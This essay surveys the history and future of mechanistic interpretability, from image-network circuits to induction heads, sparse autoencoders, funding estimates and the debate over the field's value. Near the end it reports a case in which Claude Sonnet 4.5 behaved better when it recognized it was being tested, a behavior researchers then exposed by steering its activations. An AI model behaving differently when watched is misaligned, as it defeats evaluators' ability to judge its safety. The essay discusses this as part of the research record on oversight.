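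Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four sources. They explain this partly by showing that BERT represents each source in a separate region of its activation space, and that similar sentences lie close together. The sentences that activate most strongly along almost any direction will therefore resemble one another, whether or not the direction means anything.

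In AlexNet, by contrast, Bau and colleagues had found that mixing the neurons at random removed most of the matches with recognizable concepts. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the BERT study counted each of the 768 numbers in the model's final output as a "neuron." Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that, in similar models, one could rotate such a list of numbers and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behavior. Training therefore does little to give any single number a meaning of its own.

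The neurons in a transformer's MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, are a fairer comparison with InceptionV1. Each neuron has its own activation function, which should encourage it to represent one thing. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected these neurons to be fairly easy to understand, but found them much harder. The main exception was a group of neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to short phrases with similar meanings.

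The difference fits Olah's view that rarer features lead to more superposition. A single photograph contains many vertical edges, while Olah's name might appear once in a hundred million tokens. The language neurons with a single meaning tend to respond to very common constructions, such as "would not." Olah's method was to read the weights between neurons he already understood, and a transformer had few of those to start from.

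### What the researchers kept and what they invented

Elhage and colleagues responded by leaving out the MLP layers and training tiny transformers with only one or two attention layers. This was a drastic simplification, since MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a normal transformer's parameters, and GPT-3, a large language model of the time, has 96 attention layers and 96 MLP layers.

They kept the aim of the Circuits thread but had to rethink nearly everything about how to pursue it, beginning with the residual stream. This is a list of numbers for each position in the text, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. After *n* layers it contains

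xₙ = x₀ + (output of layer 1) + … + (output of layer n)

where x₀ is the token's embedding. Any layer can therefore use the output of any earlier layer, not just the one before it. To find out how strongly two distant layers connect, a researcher multiplies the weights with which the earlier layer writes by the weights with which the later one reads.

A similar multiplication was only approximate in InceptionV1 because of a cutoff at zero. The residual stream has no cutoff, so the result is exact apart from a rescaling step. In this respect, a transformer is easier to analyze than an image network.

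Attention heads had no equivalent in InceptionV1. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and the output of one head at position *i* is

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · (W_O W_V xⱼ)

The sum runs over the current position and all earlier ones. The number Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*, and the shares add up to 1. The head calculates them from the scores

xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

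The four W's are learned weights. Researchers usually describe them separately, but Elhage and colleagues observed that they act only in pairs. The product of W_Q and W_K determines where a head takes information from, and the product of W_O and W_V determines what it does with that information. Elhage and colleagues called these the QK circuit and the OV circuit and could study each on its own.

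In a one-layer model, both circuits become tables with a row and a column for every token. With 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Large entries show, for example, that the head makes "mind" more likely when "keep" appeared earlier and the current word is "in."

The tables also explained a kind of mistake the models make. If the same head helps to predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay," it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The QK circuit connects "keep" with "in" and "at," and the OV circuit connects "keep" with "mind" and "bay," but neither matches each preposition to its noun. The researchers found many errors of this kind.

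One idea from convolutional networks did have a counterpart in transformers. An attention head that always attends to the previous token does the same job as one cell of the five-by-five grids of weights in InceptionV1's curve circuit. Elhage and colleagues show that attention is a more general form of convolution, in which the positions a head attends to can depend on the text.

### How an induction head works

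The most important circuit they found was the induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. For example, after "the red fox saw the red," it predicts "fox." The circuit needs attention heads in two different layers, so a one-layer model can't have one.

In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each word into the position after it. In the second layer, the induction head compares the current word, "red," with this copied information at every position.

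| Position | Word | Word copied from the position before | Does the copied word match "red"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | none | No |
| 2 | red | the | No |
| 3 | fox | red | Yes |
| 4 | saw | fox | No |
| 5 | the | saw | No |
| 6 | red | the | No |

The head gives most of its attention to position 3. If the matching position has a score of 5 and the others have 0, the share is

e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + 5) ≈ 0.97

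The OV circuit then raises the probability of the word at that position, "fox." The rule works for any pair of words, including pairs that never occurred in training.

The team tested the induction heads by giving the model random tokens and then repeating them, so that knowledge of English could not help. The heads still attended to the right places. Researchers had used drawn curves in a similar way to test InceptionV1's curve detectors. The team also checked that the weights had the mathematical properties that matching and copying require.

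They later found an error in their software, which had hidden some of the connections between heads. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Their explanation of the basic mechanism still held, but even this two-layer model was more complicated than they had first described.

Attention has also turned out to be harder to study than these examples suggest. In an informal 2025 update, researchers on the Transformer Circuits Thread reported significant evidence of superposition among attention heads. A single head may therefore be no more reliable as a unit of analysis than a single neuron.

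### Do the same circuits appear in different models?

*Zoom In* offered only anecdotal evidence for universality. Olah has since said that his group found curve detectors in every vision model it examined. Induction heads are the closest equivalent in language models, and researchers have tested them much more widely.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) investigated whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to improve its predictions by using earlier parts of the text. They studied 34 transformers during training and disabled attention heads more than 50,000 times. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th.

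In models with more than one layer, this ability appeared suddenly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, at the same time as induction heads formed. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. For small models, they also had direct evidence from disabling the heads. For large models, they relied mainly on correlations, which they say could have another explanation.

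Three years later, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) provided such an explanation for part of the evidence. It compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates. To find the function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many correct demonstrations of a task, inserted the average into prompts with scrambled answers, and measured how much it helped the model give the right answer.

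One study compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In seven models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function vector heads did not overlap, and in the other five they overlapped by 5 to 15%. But heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other, so disabling induction heads could also accidentally remove some of the function vector mechanism.

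Yin and Steinhardt therefore disabled heads of each kind while sparing the best heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads this way harmed learning from examples about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling function vector heads harmed it a lot. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

Induction heads still mattered more than function vector heads in most of the models under the measure used in the 2022 work, which compares the 500th token with the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads began as induction heads during training. But they conclude that their results are evidence against strong versions of universality, because a component can appear in every model and still become less important as models grow.

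Other studies compare whole circuits, but they describe them in terms of entire attention heads and MLP layers, which is much coarser than the account of the curve detectors. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) concludes that a circuit from a small model can be informative about larger models and longer training, but calls for tests on more complex circuits. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares the circuits for two tasks in one model, GPT2-Medium. In one task, the model works out which of two people in a sentence received something, and in the other it names the color of an object. About 78% of the attention heads in the two circuits were the same.

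The researchers then used what they knew about the overlap to intervene on the model, which raised its accuracy on the color task from 49.6% to 93.7%. They admit that overlap is difficult to measure, and reuse within one model is not the same as universality. Still, repairing a model's behavior is good evidence that they understood something about how it works.

Universality has more support in transformers than it had in image networks in 2020. Most of that support is for a few simple mechanisms, and finding a mechanism in a large model doesn't show how much it contributes to the model's behavior.

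### From thousands of features to millions

Sparse autoencoders gave researchers features to study in place of the neurons they could not interpret. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, focusing on a dictionary of 4,096 features. The following year, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. Nearly two-thirds of the features in the largest dictionary never activated on a sample of text.

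One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. This is the same kind of finding as CLIP's Spider-Man neuron, but the model is a transformer and the feature is a direction instead of a single neuron. It supports *Zoom In*'s definition of features as directions much better than it supports studying neurons one at a time.

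Once autoencoders gave researchers features they could name, they could go back to reading weights. *Attention feature tables in Gemma 2 residual streams* used published autoencoders to find connections between features through one attention layer of Gemma 2 2B, without running the model. This is close to the method originally used on InceptionV1, with autoencoder features in place of neurons. The connections were often "(somewhat) meaningful," and the OV circuits were generally easier to understand than the QK circuits.

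In 2025, Anthropic's researchers introduced attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another while a model answers a particular prompt. The researchers train a replacement for the model's MLP layers that produces nearly the same outputs from readable features. For each prompt, they then add back the replacement's errors so that the combined model gives the original model's answer. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reproduced the approach on GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model, with 100 million tokens of training text.

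The graphs hold the attention patterns fixed, a technique from the 2021 framework, so they show what information moved between positions but not why the model attended where it did. Anthropic's team said the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The newer method covers much more of a much larger model, but each graph describes only one prompt, whereas the curve circuit in InceptionV1 described what certain weights do for any image.

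In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 framework, reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simpler method at recognizing harmful requests in unfamiliar data. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The test measured usefulness for one purpose and did not show that the features are meaningless, but it does mean that the most successful replacement for readable neurons is still in dispute.

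### Techniques, standards and people

Very little of the software or the pictures from InceptionV1 was directly useful for transformers. The habit of looking at examples that activate a unit did carry over, as did the tools for doing it. OpenAI's Microscope website let people browse the neurons of image networks, and Anthropic built a similar website for language models, which Olah calls Lexiscope.

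The concepts lasted better. Researchers still describe language models in terms of features and circuits, and they still test explanations by changing the model and checking what happens. Some of the 2021 additions have also become standard. A course by the Bau Lab, whose head had led Network Dissection, teaches the residual stream and the QK and OV circuits from the framework paper. The Transformer Circuits Thread also adopted Distill's practice of publishing other researchers' comments and replications beside an article.

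Of the framework paper's 25 authors, only Olah was among the nine people who had written more than one of the Distill articles on feature visualization and circuits. Olah developed the basic ideas, discovered induction heads and wrote the first draft. The other main researchers, Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson and Neel Nanda, had not co-written any of the main articles on InceptionV1. Elhage found evidence that shaped the idea of the residual stream, and Olsson characterized dozens of neurons and heads.

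By 2025, more people had moved from the older projects to the newer ones. The paper that introduced attribution graphs has 27 authors, including Olah and Shan Carter from the image work. They also include Adam Pearce, who had helped write the BERT paper, and Ben Thompson and Michael Sklar, who had worked on optimizing prompts. Those two projects had exposed the limits of the older methods, and people from both helped build the newer ones.

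Work on transformer circuits could technically have begun without the image work. Induction heads appear in tiny two-layer models, and researchers can find them without feature visualization. Elhage and colleagues say that most of their mathematical observations were not new, and they credit another group with having already derived the same way of splitting a transformer into separate paths. The blogger Nostalgebraist had applied a model's final step to its earlier layers to see how a prediction develops.

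So many researchers were also studying the insides of BERT that the subject had a name, "BERTology." *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, describes one group's search for "knowledge neurons" that express particular facts. The group's methods drew little on the Circuits thread. Given all this work, researchers would probably have found induction heads eventually.

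But the BERT researchers mostly had a different goal. According to Elhage and colleagues, earlier studies of attention heads described what the heads attend to, whereas the framework paper tried to explain the whole computation. For example, an induction head's attention pattern is easy to see, but you can't tell from the pattern alone that the head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Finding that dependence requires tracing the weights between the two heads, and Olah had spent years tracing weights in InceptionV1.

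Studying transformers therefore did not technically require the image work. That work mainly helped by producing a researcher who believed that tracing weights would be fruitful and knew what a convincing result looked like. A newcomer could have taken the same approach to a small transformer in 2019, but the people who already had the models, mathematics and visualizations were mostly using them to answer other questions.

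## How much sooner could results have come, and would it have mattered?

Olah and his collaborators took almost five years to get from the DeepDream images of 2015 to the Circuits thread of March 2020. Twice as many researchers would probably have saved a few months, and more than a year only under optimistic assumptions. Whether a few months were worth paying for depends partly on how much reverse-engineering a network helps make AI safe, which is still disputed.

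### A rough estimate of the time saved

Some research steps have to happen in order. The team needed to know what the neurons in one layer detect before it could interpret the weights leading into the next. Other work, such as examining 10,000 neurons one at a time, is easy to divide among several people.

Nobody has measured how much of the work was of each kind, so the formula here is only an illustration. Suppose a result takes T years with N researchers, and a share q of that time goes to steps that must follow one another. With N′ researchers, the result takes

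T′ = T[q + (1 − q)(N/N′)^λ]

The exponent λ describes how much extra people speed up the rest of the work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers halves the time it takes, and if λ is 0, adding researchers makes no difference.

Take T as 5 years, double the number of researchers, and set λ at 0.5. The shared work then takes 0.71 times as long. If 60% of the time is sequential, the result takes

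5 × [0.6 + 0.4 × 0.71] ≈ 4.4 years

which saves about 7 months. The table gives the months saved under other assumptions.

| Sequential share of the time | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 14 | 24 |
| 60% | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| 90% | 1 | 2 | 3 |

More money also cannot shorten the work that has to be done in sequence. If that work makes up 60% of the five years, the research would still take at least three years, however many people joined.

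These figures assume that recruits are useful from their first day. If they need two years of training, the first two years pass at the old speed and only the last three go faster. With sequential and shared work spread evenly over the period, the saving of 7 months falls to about 4:

7 × 3/5 ≈ 4

Training is faster today. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind in July 2025, writes that the MATS program takes people from no experience to conference papers in a few months. A six-month delay would leave a saving of about six months. But today's trainees have tutorials, open models and experienced mentors such as Nanda, who has about 50 alumni according to MATS's profile *Neel Nanda*. No comparable mentor was available in 2016.

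### Estimates of returns to more researchers

The economist Charles Jones proposed the standard equation for returns to research in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

(1/A) dA/dt = θA^(−β)I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is the amount of research, and θ is a constant. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If I stays constant, the time needed to raise A from one level to another is proportional to I^(−λ). The term (N/N′)^λ in the interpretability formula uses the same relationship, with research measured by number of people.

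Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to American data on productivity and research from 1948 to 2014. Their best estimate of λ was 1.33, which would mean doubling research multiplies the speed of progress by 2.5. But the standard error was about 0.8, so they could not rule out a λ of 0. Research and productivity had risen together so closely that more than 60 years of data provided only about as much information about λ as three independent observations. Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, whose data they used, had assumed a λ of 1.

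Other estimates are lower. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined earlier results and found an average of around 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research by labor, which is closer to the question here. Results also depend heavily on the choice of equation. For one exponent, a single study of OECD countries gave values from 0.20 to 0.85, as listed in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022).

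The evidence closest in scale to Olah's team comes from individual careers. *Persistence and Uncertainty in the Academic Career* (2012) found that scientists' output scales with their number of coauthors, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. Scientists with twice as many coauthors would therefore tend to have 1.4 to 1.6 times as much output. This is the main reason the example uses an exponent of 0.5, but it is a weak one, because paper counts are a poor measure of discoveries, and productive scientists may attract more coauthors.

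None of these studies looked at a field of only a dozen people, where two researchers are unlikely to duplicate each other's work, so λ could be close to 1. But the next person a funder can hire for such a field may be less able than those already in it. An average also doesn't show how much particular people matter. One recruit who knew sparse coding, the older method behind sparse autoencoders, might have done more for the field than ten recruits without that knowledge.

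### A program for $14.5 million

A funder who wanted to speed up this research in 2016 could have paid for fellowships, two university groups and a few engineers. The costs below are assumptions.

| Part of the program, 2016 to 2020 | Size | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowships | 20 people, $100,000 each over two years | $2 million |
| University groups | 2 groups, $750,000 a year each | $7.5 million |
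| Software engineers | 3 people, $250,000 a year each | $3.75 million |
| A manager, and tests of the results on people | $250,000 a year | $1.25 million |
| Total | | $14.5 million |

This is just under half of what Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017, and a fifth of the budget for DARPA's explainable AI program. It is also almost exactly what Open Philanthropy awarded in 2022 across all the subjects in its call for proposals.

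The two groups, one at MIT and one around Jeff Clune in Wyoming, would have received five years of support on the condition that some of their researchers traced the weights inside a trained network. The engineers would have built shared software, which outsiders lacked until Google released Lucid in 2018. The fellows, some of them neuroscientists, would have worked within the two groups.

Hiring and training would have taken up 2016 and most of 2017. In 2018, students could have tested whether feature visualizations help people predict what a neuron does, two years before anyone ran that test. They could also have looked for the same features in many different networks, work that is easy to split among several people.

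By 2019, some fellows could have worked on the curve detectors if Olah's team had shared its unpublished results. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, Paul Christiano later suggested this as a first project for newcomers. He thought more work on the hand-written curve neurons would predictably give much cleaner results. For example, these neurons worked in grayscale, although the network processes color images. The team had also copied the network's architecture and set each weight by hand, but any efficient program that did the same job would have been nearly as good a test.

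He advised newcomers to start with curves at a single orientation, compare their version's mistakes with the original, and revise. He worried most that the project would be hard and that people would not appreciate it enough. A five-year grant would have partly protected a student from that.

If the program had added a dozen productive people by 2018, the field would have roughly doubled. According to the formula, that would have saved about 4 months on the work Olah's team was already doing.

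The program might have gained as much from something the team was not doing. Say there was one chance in four that somebody in the new groups would have applied sparse coding to neurons successfully by 2019, and that this would later have saved Anthropic's researchers 18 months. The expected saving is

0.25 × 18 = 4.5 months

Both numbers are guesses, and the second depends on the method carrying over from images to language. Even so, a funder had good reason to want the new groups to try different approaches, not just add more people to Olah's.

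### What a few months are worth in a race

Amodei sees interpretability as racing against the growing power of AI, so in his view even short delays matter. He argues that a lead of one or two years over China, which he hopes to secure through export controls on chips, could determine whether interpretability essentially works by the time AI becomes transformative. He points to how much changed in the year before he wrote, when researchers first identified millions of concepts inside a model and began to trace its reasoning.

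His forecast that interpretability will become a reliable diagnostic tool in five to ten years allows a rough calculation. Suppose it is equally likely to reach that point at any time between 2030 and 2035, and that very powerful AI arrives within the same five years. Bringing interpretability forward by 4 months then raises the chance that it is ready in time by

4 ÷ 60 ≈ 7 percentage points

If the stakes are as high as Amodei believes, gaining 4 months would be an extraordinary return on $14.5 million. But if very powerful AI arrives in 2027, as he fears it might, interpretability comes too late even with that gain.

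Amodei doesn't accept such a sharp cutoff. He says partial success also counts, because each advance makes it easier to look inside models and find problems. In one experiment at Anthropic, a "red team" deliberately gave a model a flaw and several "blue teams" found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

A bigger problem with the calculation is that 4 months gained in 2019 need not still be 4 months in 2030. Interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to a few hundred in about five years, and a large field can quickly repeat what a small one did slowly. Take some shared work that would occupy 12 people for 4 months. If λ is 0.5, 200 people need

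4 × (12/200)^0.5 ≈ 1 month

Most of the head start then disappears, unless the early work was a necessary step toward later results or made the field grow sooner. Training people can lead to that earlier growth, so fellowships may have been the most valuable part of the program even though they were the slowest to produce papers.

### The argument that the approach doesn't work

Getting results sooner would have mattered little if the research was taking the wrong approach. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that more than a decade of mechanistic interpretability research has produced "roughly nonexistent" returns.

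Part of their case is that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while such an explanation may be no longer than a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behavior, engineers could presumably build a much smaller model that did the same things. Meteorologists, they add, don't forecast the weather by following every molecule.

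They also review the record, including the doubts about feature visualization, BERT's neurons and sparse autoencoders. They cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers spent months finding the components responsible for one task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

The list is selective. It includes saliency maps as a failure of mechanistic interpretability, although they never explained how a network's weights work. It leaves out curve detectors and induction heads, which are among the best-understood mechanisms in any network. Including them would make the science look better, but it is hard to name a model that either discovery has made safer.

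*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies to skeptics with examples of practical benefits. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for attributing a classifier's decisions to parts of an image, and it helped them find a better classifier. Induction heads later helped researchers design better state space models, an alternative to transformers. These benefits are real, but several of them made AI more capable. In Amodei's race between interpretability and AI capabilities, such results speed up capabilities too.

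Hendrycks prefers a top-down approach called representation engineering, which uses patterns of activity across many neurons to detect or change a model's behavior. He helped develop it, so he is not a neutral judge of the alternatives. If he is right, the $14.5 million would mostly have produced disappointing results sooner. Finding a dead end early can save other people time, but researchers in 2019 would have had trouble recognizing this one. For example, DeepMind's team lost enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders partly because of a test that used harmful requests to modern chatbots, which did not exist in 2019.

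### The pragmatic turn and the reply to it

Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. In his interview with Wiblin, he described moving from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal." *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that their team at DeepMind changed direction because it was disappointed by its own and others' progress toward full understanding. The team now chooses a problem that matters for safety, finds a task on which it can measure progress, and tries the simplest methods first.

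Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behavior in existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because it had become much better at recognizing when it was being tested. Researchers used two contrasting prompts to find a direction *v* in the model's activations that represented this awareness. They then subtracted it while the model worked:

h′ = h − αv

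Here h is the model's usual activation and α sets the strength of the change. The rate of bad behavior rose to about 8%. Subtracting *v* might in principle have caused some of that behavior instead of revealing it, but Nanda and colleagues don't think it did.

This is probably the clearest practical success in the dispute, and reverse-engineering contributed little to it. The researchers understood very little of what the model was doing, and sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, worked no better than a direction found from one pair of prompts. Funding circuits research in 2016 would have done little to bring this result forward. People had predicted that models would notice when they were being tested, but apart from minor cases nobody observed this before 2025, so there was little to study.

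The people trained by such a program could still have been useful. Nanda and colleagues say that the skills and tools of reverse-engineering transfer well to their new work. They also admit that curiosity-driven research may produce the most important breakthroughs, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. Their advice is meant for the next person joining a field where they think such research is already too popular, so it is a poor guide to 2016, when hardly anyone was trying to read a network's weights.

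Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the original aim the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares full understanding to using a debugger, which shows a programmer what each part of a program is doing. Without one, the programmer has to guess from a few printed messages. He also expects future AI to differ from current models, so he wants to know why a safety method works and when it might stop working.

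His evidence is that explanations are getting simpler. In 2022, researchers explained how a language model works out which of two people in a sentence received something. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and it left out the MLP layers. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) trained models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Gao says that these models do tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and that a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day.

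The comparison favors the new method because Gao's team built its models to be easy to understand, while the earlier researchers worked with an existing model. Gao concedes this but thinks the technique could be extended to existing models. He also admits that every current method still scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised.

One commenter on his post doubts that the goal is possible. A person might answer a particular question by looking up only the relevant part of a model, as a programmer does with a large program. But to be certain of the answer, they would also have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model changes it. The commenter still wants the research to continue, since it may produce new tools and apply to very different future systems.

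The dispute continued into 2026. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that a field can't pursue both understanding and better test scores because the scores end up taking priority. It warns that a tool for translating a model's activations into words can invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect. Supporters of full understanding also still have much to do on small models. In January 2026, the post *AlgZoo* presented "uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters," about a thirtieth of the number in the curve circuit.
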